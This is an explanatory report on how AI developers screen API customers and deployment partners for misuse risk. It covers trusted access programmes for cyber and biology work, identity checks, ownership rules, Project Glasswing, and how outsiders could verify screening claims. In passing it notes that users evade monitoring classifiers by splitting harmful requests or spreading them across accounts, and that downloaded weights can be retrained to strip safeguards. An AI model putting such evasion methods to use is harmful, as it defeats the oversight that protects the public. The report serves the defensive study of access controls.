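# Checking whether AI developers screen customers and deployment partners for misuse risk

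## What is customer screening, and what would it mean to verify it?

Customer screening means deciding, before or during access, whether a person or organisation may use an AI model or one of its less restricted versions. Developers of advanced models present it as a defence against misuse. For example, a model that can find flaws in software helps intruders as readily as it helps the people who repair them. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It gave selected organisations access to the model under a scheme called Project Glasswing and did not offer it for general sale.

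The companies that screen customers also depend on revenue from them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a structural conflict of interest in which developers pursue capability, speed and market position while judging for themselves when a system is too risky to release. The same conflict affects decisions about individual customers. Outsiders see few of the applications, refusals and commercial terms, so they can rarely tell whether a developer accepted or refused a customer on the basis of risk.

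Misuse risk is the likelihood that a customer, or someone acting through that customer, uses a model to cause harm, weighted by how severe the harm would be. A customer who might, with low probability, use the model to help make a biological weapon can therefore pose a greater risk than one who will almost certainly use it to send spam.

### The parties

The developer trains the model. Most businesses use it through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send text to the developer's servers, where the model runs, and receive an answer. The API customer is whoever holds the account. Many API customers have end users, who type into an app and may not know whose model answers them.

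A deployment partner is an organisation the developer selects to receive a model or capability that is not generally available, or to offer the model to others. Cloud platforms such as Amazon Bedrock sell access to several developers' models alongside their own computing services. A reseller is a business, authorised or not, that passes a developer's model on to customers the developer may never have screened. Governments can also affect who gets access. Anthropic restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations after the US government approved, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the product page for its most restricted models.

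Each link in this chain further separates the developer from the people using its model. A developer that carefully vets its API customers may still know nothing about the thousands of people using a customer's chatbot, and has to rely on the customer to police them. If an unauthorised reseller is involved, the developer may not even know that the end users exist.

### Why refusal depends on hosting

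A model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that are set in training and determine its output. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, or publish them for anyone to download. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) compared hosted access, which lets people use a model without getting a copy of it, to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. With hosted access, the developer can require a login, set rules, watch for breaches and close accounts.

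*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) gives a fuller list of what a developer that hosts its model can do: monitor usage, limit the rate of requests, detect anomalies, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and withdraw the model. Once someone downloads the weights, the developer loses all these powers over that copy. Whoever holds the copy can remove its safety mechanisms and pass on the modified model without the developer's knowledge.

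When OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published two open-weight models, it acknowledged in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that determined attackers could retrain them for harm and that it would have no way to add protections or revoke access. A developer that cannot choose its users has to consider what the most dangerous of them could do, so before release OpenAI retrained the larger model as an attacker might. Its internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even this version did not reach the company's "High" capability level for biological and chemical risk or for cyber risk.

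Hosts have limited control over downloadable model weights. *Beyond Release* (2025) mentions, for example, that a host can require an account before download and can later remove the weights from distribution platforms. Neither measure affects copies already made, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) points out that nobody can recall all of them. Enforceable screening is therefore mostly limited to hosted models.

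### Screening, monitoring and safeguards

Screening determines who gets access to a model, monitoring tracks what customers do with that access, and model safeguards determine what the model refuses to do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, made similar distinctions in a 2025 report on protective measures, using the terms "access control", "detection and intervention", and "behavioural alignment". Access control is slightly broader than screening because it also covers limits on what the model itself may access, such as files or the internet.

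A developer that bans a thousand accounts for misuse has shown that it monitors use, but it may have approved all of those accounts without screening them.

The three measures can partly substitute for one another. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June 2026 with safeguards against infrastructure hacking and sensitive biological questions, and offered Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic therefore had to rely on its choice of customers to prevent some of the misuse that the lifted safeguards would have blocked. Such arrangements, which developers call trusted access programmes, give vetted users more capabilities or fewer refusals than ordinary users get.

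Access can also come in degrees. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) outlines a range of schemes for cyber defence. The most open gives many start-ups and established vendors early access. In the most restrictive, the operator keeps a highly capable system to itself and runs simulated attacks as a service for other organisations.

Screening can narrow some of the gaps in monitoring. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that users can evade some automated classifiers by splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking steps or spreading it across accounts, and identity checks make extra accounts harder to open. The Forum also suggests that access controls without detailed monitoring might be more appropriate for customers who handle classified material. Preventing misuse then depends mostly on the decision to grant access, and any later misuse leaves less evidence.

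Know-your-customer (KYC) checks, a term from banking, establish who a customer is, who owns it and what it intends to do. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, contrasts a genuine security firm looking for vulnerabilities at a bank with an unknown entity in North Korea asking for the same capability. A developer might ask for identity documents, a stated purpose and evidence of responsible use. Both sides spend time and money on this, and it ties people's real names to what they type. KYC checks also only supply facts, so a developer can know exactly who a customer is and still accept it for a bad reason.

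### Verifiable claims

Checking whether a developer screens for misuse risk requires a claim that evidence could disprove. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) defines verifiable claims as falsifiable statements whose likelihood can be assessed using evidence and arguments. Verification in this sense does not require mathematical proof. According to the paper, the certainty we can reach varies from claim to claim, and some important claims cannot be verified at all.

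Their sample of typical promises from AI developers includes one not to create or sell systems intended to cause harm, and one to act in line with society's interests. They observed that such claims are often too vague for anyone to assess from public information. "We screen customers for misuse risk" is also too vague, because a company could say it truthfully whether it rejects half its applicants or one in a million.

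For structure they turned to safety engineering, where the aviation, nuclear and defence industries use a scheme known as claims, arguments and evidence:

- A **claim** is an assertion put forward for general acceptance, usually about a property of a system or one of its parts. A claim that supports a larger argument is a subclaim, and one asserted without justification is an assumption.
- **Evidence** is the basis for justifying a claim. It can come from design, the development process, past experience, testing or formal analysis.
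- An **argument** links the evidence to the claim. It may be deterministic, probabilistic or qualitative, and in engineering it should be explicit.

Applying the scheme to screening shows which assumptions a claim depends on. Suppose a developer claims that, during one quarter, nobody gained access to a model with reduced safeguards before staff had completed a risk assessment. The evidence would be the decision records, which show each application, its risk assessment, the outcome, the reasons and who approved it. The argument is that the claim holds if every account with access has such a record and every assessment is dated before the approval. But this assumes that the records are complete and that nobody altered the dates. A checker can turn each assumption into a subclaim with its own evidence, for instance by comparing the records with server logs of the accounts that used the model.

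### Four claims inside one sentence

"We screen for misuse risk" bundles together four claims, and they get harder to establish as one goes down the list.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Finding that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| A policy exists | Written criteria with a date, a scope and named decision-makers | Staff had no criteria when they decided |
| The policy is followed | Decision records for acceptances and refusals, matched to live accounts; applications made as a test | Accounts with access and no assessment on file |
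| The policy tracks real risk | Expert review of the criteria; risk ratings compared with later misuse | Customers rated safe misuse the model as often as those rated risky |
| Revenue does not override it | Assessments completed before anyone discussed price; a log of exceptions; applicants of equal risk and unequal value compared | Large accounts approved at risk ratings that sink small ones |

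A document can establish whether a screening policy exists, provided the policy is specific enough that staff could violate it. A rule that staff will "consider risk" fails this test because it forbids nothing. Whether staff follow the policy depends on how they handle every case, including those with no paperwork, so a few examples chosen by the developer prove little.

Following a screening policy does not ensure that the screening tracks risk, as Amazon's cloud platform illustrates. According to AWS's *Request access to models*, first-time users of Anthropic's models on Bedrock must fill in a form with their company name, website, industry, intended users and a description of their use. Access is granted immediately once the form is successfully submitted, and one of the platform's technical routes to the models does not require the form. For the separate government cloud, the instructions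 do describe access as depending on the answers. On the ordinary route, software enforces the policy, but no one can review the answers before access is granted, so a customer who gives a plausible but false description gets in as quickly as one who tells the truth. The answers may still help Anthropic if it later investigates an account.

Brundage and colleagues (2026) distinguish verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which measures or analyses the properties of a system or organisation. A checker can verify that a screening policy exists and that staff follow it. Judging whether the policy's decisions match the actual risk of misuse requires evaluation, and the data for this are poor because serious misuse is rare, monitoring catches only part of it, and nobody can observe what refused applicants would have done with access.

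Revenue is the hardest of the four to verify because the claim is about something that did not happen. A revenue override occurs when expected income reverses the decision that the risk assessment alone would have led to. No file records what a company would have decided if it had expected little income from the customer. The best available evidence is indirect: the order in which staff did things, who could overrule whom, and what people say in interviews. Brundage and colleagues include governance records and staff interviews in the non-public material that auditors should see.

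Screening files could mislead even if they show no overrides. *Beyond Release* lists competitive pressure towards wider access and less friction among the forces acting on companies that host models. A developer under that pressure might write lenient criteria and then apply them faithfully. Commercial interests would then have shaped the policy without overriding any single decision.

### GPT-2 and GPT-3

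The first prominent case involved research partners rather than customers. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that generates text, but published only a small version, citing the danger of malicious use. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI recast the withholding as a "staged release" in May. The company's own report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), defended this approach as allowing time to analyze risks between releases of successively larger versions. The first version had 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and OpenAI followed it with versions of 355 million in May and 774 million in August. In August OpenAI also announced that four institutions were studying the unreleased version, which had 1,558 million parameters, under a non-commercial agreement. Cornell University was examining how readily people believe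 machine-written disinformation, the Middlebury Institute how extremists might use the model, the University of Oregon its biases, and the University of Texas at Austin whether its output can be detected. Their findings were to inform the decision on the full model, which OpenAI published that November. In the August announcement, OpenAI named the partners and their projects but gave no criteria for choosing them. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later proposed that a neutral third party, perhaps a "staged release board", choose who receives early access, partly so that recipients would not fear losing it after an unflattering finding.

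Selection became a commercial matter with GPT-3 in June 2020. OpenAI kept the weights and opened an API in private beta, limited to approved customers and use cases. Before an application could go live, reviewers asked how open-ended and risky it was, how the applicant would deal with misuse and who the end users were. OpenAI said it chose an API over open release because the API would bring in income to pay for its work, smaller firms would find so large a model expensive and difficult to run themselves, and OpenAI could respond to misuse. By March 2021, VentureBeat reported, tens of thousands of developers were using GPT-3 in more than 300 apps. That November, OpenAI (2021) abolished the waiting list for developers in supported countries and credited "safety progress", pointing to models that followed instructions better and a free content filter. It kept the review before launch and the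 monitoring. Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-3 gets a little bit more open* (2021) took the move as a sign that the company thought it could monitor usage well enough. That may be right, but ending the waiting list also let in paying customers, and OpenAI did not disclose in either announcement how many applicants it had refused or why. An outsider could confirm that a policy existed, because OpenAI had published the questions, but could not confirm anything further down the list.

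## How do developers decide which API customers to accept?

An ordinary API customer in late 2026 faces less scrutiny than the first users of GPT-3 did. To open an account, a customer registers, accepts the terms and sets up billing. The developer may ask for proof of identity if the customer later requests a model or feature that ordinary accounts lack, and it reserves the most sensitive capabilities for members of a trusted access programme. Some customers cannot get even an ordinary account because of where they or their owners are based. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all publish at least some of what applicants must submit, but much less about how reviewers weigh it.

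### Ordinary accounts and organisation verification

An ordinary OpenAI account gives access to the company's general-purpose models with their standard safeguards. OpenAI expects customers to use these models without special approval for security tasks such as reviewing and patching their own code. Because OpenAI knows little about each customer at this level, it relies mostly on the models' refusals and on monitoring to prevent misuse.

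OpenAI may require further checks before a customer can use certain models or features. Its *API Organization Verification* describes a business check and an identity check, and some features require both. For the business check, an organisation gives its legal name and address and, if asked, its tax or registration number, official documents and a description of what it does. OpenAI may compare these with official records and carry out "compliance or risk screening". For the identity check, a person photographs a physical government ID and may have to take a selfie. Each person can verify only one account or organisation.

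Singh reports in *OpenAI introduces ID verification process for access to upcoming AI models* that OpenAI introduced the process to reduce unsafe use of its models. An ID check deters people who want to stay anonymous, but a customer's real name reveals little about what they intend. The risk screening might reveal more, though OpenAI does not explain what it screens for or what result leads to a refusal. Most of the common reasons it gives for failure are clerical, such as a blurred document or a name that does not match. Another is that the organisation "does not meet current eligibility requirements", which is too vague to show what disqualified it.

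A customer that fails OpenAI's verification can keep using the models it already had. For those models, OpenAI still relies on safeguards and monitoring, even if the screening found something worrying.

### Exclusion by country and ownership

Anthropic's terms prohibit the use of its services in certain regions because of legal, regulatory and security risks. Companies from those regions still gained access, for example through subsidiaries in other countries. In response, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to organisations controlled by owners in those regions, wherever the organisations operate. This includes any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered there. A software firm in Singapore that is 60% owned by a Chinese parent company therefore cannot be a customer. If the parent owned 40%, the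 firm would fall below the threshold, but Anthropic could still decide that the parent controlled it and refuse access.

The 50% threshold is among the most precise criteria that any developer has published. Someone with a customer's name and ownership records could check whether Anthropic had broken its own rule. It is also hard for an applicant to evade the rule by lying about its plans, because the rule doesn't consider intended use. For the same reason, it treats a maker of hospital software and a front company for a foreign military alike if both exceed the threshold.

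Anthropic gave more than one reason for the change. Governments such as China's can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and the companies might build applications that end up serving the military. They might also use Anthropic's models to improve their own through distillation (training one model on another's output), and then compete with American and allied companies. The first concern is about misuse, while the second is at least partly commercial. The rule addresses both, so it cannot show which mattered more, even though TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) put the revenue at stake in the hundreds of millions.

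OpenAI also restricts access by location. It accepts identity documents only from supported countries and territories, and its trusted access programme for cyber security is not open in every region.

### What an access review could involve

Country rules and identity checks exclude some customers, but they do not determine whether a particular applicant should have access to a dangerous capability. In 2025, Google DeepMind outlined a fuller review for models with dual-use capabilities, which can help both defenders and attackers.

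To decide which uses justify access, the developer would first work out who might misuse the capability and how, and weigh this against the benefits. Applicants would then submit a statement of intended use, much as many universities make researchers submit plans for dual-use experiments to a review body. Because an applicant can lie, the developer would keep checking whether the customer's queries matched the statement. Banks already look for similar warning signs, such as connections from high-risk countries, activity far above what the customer predicted, or a change in who owns the account.

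The developer would also examine the applicant. DeepMind based this approach on banking, where know-your-customer (KYC) checks include checking government ID and searching lists of known or suspected terrorists. Riskier customers face further checks, which can include identifying everyone who ultimately owns the organisation and searching the news for links to crime. Unlike a bank, an AI developer can also look at what the applicant has previously asked its models.

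Finally, the developer has to keep unapproved users from accessing the capability. It could offer versions of the model with and without the capability, and let only approved users reach the version that has it, through a separate secured connection. Alternatively, everyone could use the same service, and the system would check for permission only when a request involved the sensitive capability, so most customers wouldn't need vetting.

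DeepMind described access controls in AI as still emerging. Its outline does not specify who should make the final decision, whether sales staff may take part, or what should happen when a valuable customer looks risky. Current programmes disclose little about these questions either.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

Daybreak Access, also called Trusted Access for Cyber, is OpenAI's trusted access programme for cyber security. OpenAI added two tiers, Blue and Red, in August 2026, as it announced in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*.

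| Access | What it unlocks | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | General-purpose models with standard safeguards | No application needed |
| Daybreak Blue | Fewer refusals on some general-purpose models, such as GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Individuals and organisations |
| Daybreak Red | Fewer refusals on further models, including the flagship Astra models; access to GPT-5.6 Cyber, and to GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval | Organisations |

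The Blue tier is for defensive work, such as analysing malware or deciding which reported flaws to fix first. The Red tier also covers work that closely resembles an attack, such as penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission) and writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw). Both tiers keep some safeguards. An organisation's approval takes effect only when an administrator turns Daybreak on for particular users or projects, so a company can limit it to its security team.

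Individuals can apply only for Blue, although OpenAI acknowledges that some may have Red access "as an exception". To start the identity check, an applicant must be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan and switch on Advanced Account Security, which disables password sign-in. They also need a physical security key, a small device holding a login credential that is hard for attackers to copy. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, the check runs through the company Persona and includes a government ID, KYC checks and signals such as the health of the applicant's device. The check ties a real person to the account, and the key makes it harder for a thief to use that account later. Completing all the steps does not guarantee approval.

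Individuals who get access this way therefore have to pay, but only a small amount. Payment details may also help OpenAI identify people, so the requirement may not be purely commercial.

Organisations fill in a form, currently OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, which starts with a question about whether the applicant is a government body or is working on behalf of one. An earlier version from 2026 had separate parts for the organisation, its contact person, its relationship to OpenAI and its intended use. The question about the relationship may have had an innocent purpose, such as finding the applicant's existing account, but the answer could also have shown a reviewer that the applicant was already a large customer. The terms that accompanied the form did not explain how reviewers would use the answer or bar them from considering how much the applicant spent.

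Under those terms, applicants had to guarantee that their answers were true and report any material changes. A false answer counted as a serious breach of contract. Applicants also took on OpenAI's liability for harm to third parties from prohibited use of their access, except for government bodies that the law prevents from agreeing to this. Such terms encourage honesty mainly among organisations with money and a reputation to lose, since a criminal group behind a shell company has little reason to fear a lawsuit.

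OpenAI evaluates requests on factors "such as" the following four:

- identity and trust verification
- risk considerations
- the intended use case
- the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem"

Reviewers can check an identity against documents and later compare the stated use with what the customer does, but "risk considerations" is too vague to test. The last factor makes sense, because fixing a flaw in widely used software protects more people than fixing one on a small company's website. But the organisations best placed to protect others include large technology and security companies, which are also likely to spend a lot on AI. A reviewer who favoured big accounts might therefore approve many of the same applicants as one who cared only about public benefit.

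OpenAI says that a commercial agreement or purchase alone does not guarantee access. This leaves open whether reviewers count a contract in an applicant's favour.

The terms of the earlier form also let OpenAI take any action after approval that it considered necessary "in its sole discretion" to protect the "safety, security and integrity of the Services or its business". It could suspend a customer without a refund, demand more documents or impose new conditions. A developer has good reason to want such powers, because it may need to act within hours if it suspects an attack. But because the clause covers the business as well as safety, a customer cut off for commercial reasons would struggle to argue that OpenAI had broken the contract. The clause is not evidence that OpenAI has ever cut off a customer for such reasons.

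Approved customers may use Daybreak only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test. They may not resell it or build it into products for their own customers. Security companies that want to do this can go through the separate Daybreak Cyber Partner Program, which OpenAI expanded in *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026). Customers who buy through Amazon Bedrock still need OpenAI's approval. Customers can ordinarily access Anthropic's models on Bedrock without such a review beforehand.

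### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic publishes more detail about the evidence it wants. Its *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers, which cover the Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models and took effect in October 2026.

| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming reported flaws | Individuals and organisations | No default limit | Two days |
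| Red Team Access | Penetration testing, developing attack tools and exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

Applicants for Defense Access verify their identity or business, describe their security work and accept the terms. Organisations also attest that they have security controls, such as requiring more than a password to log in. Anthropic aims to decide within two days, so reviewers probably rely heavily on the identity check and the applicant's own description.

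Red Team Access requires outside evidence, and a penetration testing firm can offer any one of several credentials, including a recent credit for discovering a software flaw, full membership of an international forum of incident response teams, or accreditation from a recognised testing scheme. A smaller firm without any of these must have been registered as a business for at least a year and have public information about its services and two testers with offensive security certificates. It must also supply a recent client reference or a redacted report or statement of work. A company with its own attack team must give the team's name, leader and approximate size, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

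Anthropic asks applicants for links to registries and certification directories that it can check itself, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot is usually not enough. An auditor with access to the files could repeat many of these checks. The credentials mostly show that a firm is real and competent, but such a firm can still employ someone dishonest. To limit that risk, Anthropic restricts the number of users and requires Red Team applicants to attest that they carry out background checks. It also says that meeting the listed requirements does not guarantee approval, so an outsider cannot tell from them why a qualified firm was rejected.

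An October 2026 version of the same page came closer to explaining refusals. In it, Anthropic gave five considerations that might count against an organisation:

- **The nature of its work.** Organisations whose main business is not defensive might be ineligible.
- **Verification.** Anthropic had to be able to confirm who the organisation was and what it did.
- **Its environment.** Anthropic considered the local laws and the risk that someone might divert the capabilities or force the organisation to share them.
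- **Its customers.** Anthropic took more care with organisations that mainly served military, intelligence or law enforcement bodies.
- **The tier.** Higher levels of access had stricter requirements.

These are recognisably about misuse, and none mentions the applicant's value as a customer, but they are broad. Two reviewers could disagree about how much of a company's work counts as defensive, or whether it "primarily" serves the police. A later version of the page omits the list, though it has much more on the evidence that applicants need.

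The caution about military and intelligence customers contrasts with OpenAI's approach, which includes a government version of its programme limited to lawful defensive work on approved missions. However, Anthropic also accepts applications from government attack-testing teams. The two companies could reach different decisions about the same contractor because they judge the danger differently, so an outsider could not safely conclude that one of them was chasing revenue.

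Anthropic works with the US government to review every organisation that applies for Specialized Access. Applicants must show that they have authority to test critical systems and explain what Red Team Access does not let them do. Existing members of Project Glasswing moved to this tier without needing new approval for current models.

Members of any tier need separate approval to use the model for their own customers. Anthropic accepts applications for managed services, in which the member's staff operate the model and the customer sees only finished work. It also accepts applications for some defensive products whose users cannot direct the model or see its raw output. Products that let outsiders give the model instructions are not yet eligible. Anthropic avoids having to vet each end user by limiting what they can do.

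Anthropic's commercial staff are involved at a few points. Customers with committed contracts who want Mythos through a cloud platform get a form from their Anthropic account team, but this happens after approval and appears to concern billing and setup. Exemptions from data retention matter more. Anthropic normally keeps programme members' data so that it can look for misuse, but some organisations have exemptions that let them use the programme without this storage. Anthropic tells Amazon Bedrock customers to ask their account team about getting an exemption, and its original application form, *Cyber Use Case*, referred organisations with no data retention to a sales representative. Account and sales staff might just pass these requests to safety staff for a decision. But because an exemption weakens monitoring, whoever grants it is making a decision about misuse risk, and the public instructions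 do not identify that person.

Anthropic also reserves the right to review, narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion". Unlike OpenAI's clause, this one depends on Anthropic seeing activity that violates its policies, so a commercial reason alone might not be enough.

### Biology programmes

OpenAI's biology programmes put more weight on the applicant's institution. To get broader access to the general-purpose models, an organisation fills in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. The applicant must prove their identity, their affiliation and their authority to apply, and the research must fit the institution's mission. The form also asks about channels for reporting misconduct, regular reviews of who has access, background checks where appropriate and a named person responsible for insider threats. Members must report suspected misuse within 24 hours. The questions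 about insiders make sense because a respectable laboratory can pass every identity check and still employ someone who wants to cause harm.

OpenAI has a separate process for deciding who can use GPT-Rosalind, its family of models for life sciences research. At launch in April 2026, the model was available to qualified enterprise customers in the United States. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (OpenAI, 2026) names three principles for deciding on access: beneficial use, strong governance and safety oversight, and controlled access with good security. An organisation has to be doing legitimate research with "clear public benefit", have controls against misuse and limit the model to approved users. An inspector could check the controls, but public benefit is harder to judge, and a promising drug might provide it while also bringing OpenAI a large contract. In September,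 OpenAI opened the programme to eligible organisations worldwide and announced that published prices would apply from October.

The programme now has two tiers, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. Discovery supports everyday tasks such as reviewing literature and planning experiments. Research supports frontier biological work and includes a newer model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research. Users approved for Discovery need a further review to use Research. OpenAI monitors Discovery users more strictly, even though their model is less capable, because closer screening partly replaces monitoring for Research users.

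A company needs an Enterprise or Business agreement to apply for access to GPT-Rosalind, though buying a subscription does not by itself give access. The requirement is more explicit in OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, which lets models answer in more detail on dual-use topics. Only select institutions with service agreements are eligible, so a laboratory without one cannot apply, however low its risk. The requirement may have a security purpose, because a contract gives OpenAI legal remedies and a known person to call. But it also makes a commercial relationship a condition of entry, and institutions must request the application from their OpenAI account representative, a commercial employee.

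OpenAI does not always require customers to bring in much revenue. American university laboratories can apply for GPT-Rosalind through an academic plan with free seats. In *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, OpenAI offers to sponsor access for trusted developers who build defences against biological threats. These schemes suggest that OpenAI does not reserve sensitive access for the customers who pay the most, although they do not show how it treats applicants who do pay.

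Anthropic keeps biology separate from its cyber programme, so a company approved for penetration testing still faces the usual biology safeguards. Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* mentions several verification programmes that customers can apply for through the same portal, some of which give access to models that are not generally available.

### Google's programmes

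Google publishes the least about how it chooses customers. When it announced a restricted cybersecurity model in July 2026, it published no selection criteria, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026). Google initially gave access to governments and trusted partners.

In September, Google launched the Fairwind Program, which combines a newer cyber model with a tool that finds and repairs flaws. The programme gave priority to governments, operators of critical infrastructure and makers of widely used technology (Flynn, 2026, *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*). It already had more than 650 participants. These priorities indicate whose early access Google thinks would benefit society most, but not what would disqualify a telecommunications company or a hospital.

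Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes background checks that verify applicants' security history and examine their "record of ethical operations". Participants must have strong login protection, give access only to their internal security teams, and track those teams' use. An outsider could test whether a participant had these protections. Whether its record is ethical enough depends on a standard that Google has not published, since it refers only to partners who "meet our criteria".

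Applicants contact their Google Cloud account team. Google tells non-customers how to become Cloud customers, so the programme can bring in new cloud business as well as protect infrastructure. Account managers might simply pass applications to a security team. If they also decide which applications to pass on, they could exclude some organisations before anyone assesses their risk, and a review of the security team's files would miss those organisations.

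Google DeepMind's *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026) describes giving "trusted researchers" access to its latest systems to help design vaccines and other countermeasures. In the year before the announcement, Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs advanced more than 15 partnerships with governments, biosecurity organisations and research groups. The announcement gives examples of what partners do with the systems, but no criteria for deciding who counts as trusted.

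### Refusals and appeals

An applicant to OpenAI's cyber programme complained on the company's forum in 2026, in a thread titled *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*. The poster claimed to be a security researcher at a large company who had got into Anthropic's programme instantly. Persona accepted the poster's ID, but OpenAI's page then showed a message that the identity could not be verified or that the account was ineligible. Four or five more attempts ended the same way. A colleague on the same team was approved after trying several devices. The poster suspected a bug, perhaps caused by mistakenly applying through the form for organisations first.

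This is one person's unconfirmed account, and it cannot show how often this happens. A software fault, an undisclosed risk signal or an ordinary eligibility rule could each have produced the same message. The reply from OpenAI's support staff is more informative because it described the general policy, under which staff could not override or explain a result and the process allowed no retries or appeals.

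OpenAI has since changed part of that policy and now lets applicants try again if the verification page offers another attempt. Support staff still cannot override a decision or give details of the checks behind it. Organisation verification has changed in a similar way. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, an earlier forum thread about a verification that had locked because of a language mismatch, staff ruled out any retry. The current guidance refers customers to their notice for any retry or appeal that may be available. As of late 2026, OpenAI still withholds its reasons and promises no general right of appeal.

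Verification errors happen in practice. OpenAI recently corrected a technical issue in its verification process and removed access from the individual Blue accounts affected. It apologised and invited those users to reapply under the current requirements, but did not guarantee that they would regain access. OpenAI did not explain in its notice what had gone wrong or how many people had lost access.

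The other developers treat applicants somewhat differently. Anthropic lets them reapply to its cyber programme after seven days and recommends doing so if they have stronger evidence. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says staff can look at verification records to review an appeal, so at least some identity decisions can be challenged. Google promises to respond to partners who meet its criteria, but it is unclear whether other applicants will hear back.

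Developers have a legitimate reason to keep some details secret. If OpenAI told applicants exactly which signal had led to a refusal, an attacker could change that signal and apply again. A developer would reveal much less by giving a broad reason, such as that it could not confirm the organisation's identity or that the proposed work fell outside the programme. An honest applicant could then correct a mistake, and researchers could collect the stated reasons and look for patterns.

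## How are partners chosen for the most restricted models?

Most trusted access programmes start with an application, but Anthropic had already chosen the first organisations to use Claude Mythos Preview when it announced the model in April 2026. By the end of June, the US government was also helping to decide who could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Neither the companies nor the government publish their reasons, so someone who wants to know why a particular organisation has access may now have to ask both the company and the government.

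### Project Glasswing

Anthropic set up Project Glasswing so that defenders could find and repair flaws before attackers had similar models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, the launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, but Anthropic did not name them.

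Several launch partners had other business with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell its models on their cloud platforms, where participants could use Mythos Preview. These three companies and Nvidia had also invested in Anthropic or committed to do so. Anthropic put Amazon's total investment at $8 billion in November 2024. A year later, Microsoft committed up to $5 billion and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft. Anthropic and OpenAI often included major enterprise customers when they chose who could use their most powerful models, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report.

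These ties do not show that Anthropic chose its partners for money. Apple, Google and Microsoft make the operating systems and browsers that most people use, and much of the internet runs on Linux and on the three big cloud platforms. Someone who cared only about security would probably have picked many of the same partners. The names of the 40-odd undisclosed organisations would be more informative, because a large customer with little critical software would stand out among them.

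The first participants did not have to bring Anthropic much revenue straight away. Anthropic charged $25 per million input tokens (small chunks of text) and $125 per million output tokens, but committed up to $100 million in usage credits. It also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

On 2 June, Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the first 50 or so partners had by then found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Many of the new partners worked in industries that the first group had barely covered, such as power, water and healthcare. Others were companies or non-profits whose code many other organisations rely on.

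Anthropic also said the partners were alike in that a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

The criterion is less precise than the figure suggests. It applies to "most" partners, so some qualified on other grounds. Anthropic made the estimates itself and did not explain how it counted the people affected. For example, a flaw in a small software component used in a billion phones might count as affecting everyone who owns one, or only those whose phones an attacker could realistically reach. An outsider applying the rule to a regional electricity company could not be sure of reaching the same answer as Anthropic.

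The criterion also measures how much damage an attack on the partner could do. That is a reason to help the partner, but it doesn't show how likely the partner's staff are to misuse the model or let someone steal access to it. A telecommunications company with 200 million subscribers would easily meet the criterion even if its security were careless.

Anthropic addressed that risk separately by requiring each new organisation to meet its security requirements before getting access. The June announcement did not list these requirements, and the closest published equivalent is the controls for Specialized Access, the tier that Glasswing members later joined. Organisations in this tier must attest that they use phishing-resistant login methods, replace API keys at least every seven days, control the devices their staff use, limit outbound network connections and carry out background checks.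 An auditor could inspect these measures, but Anthropic's public instructions describe only an attestation.

Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that Anthropic declined to name the 150 new participants. Anthropic has also not published how it ranked candidates, how many it turned down or why. Keeping the names secret has a security reason, since a full list would tell attackers which organisations have accounts worth stealing. That reason is weaker for withholding the number of refusals, and it hardly applies to withholding how candidates were ranked.

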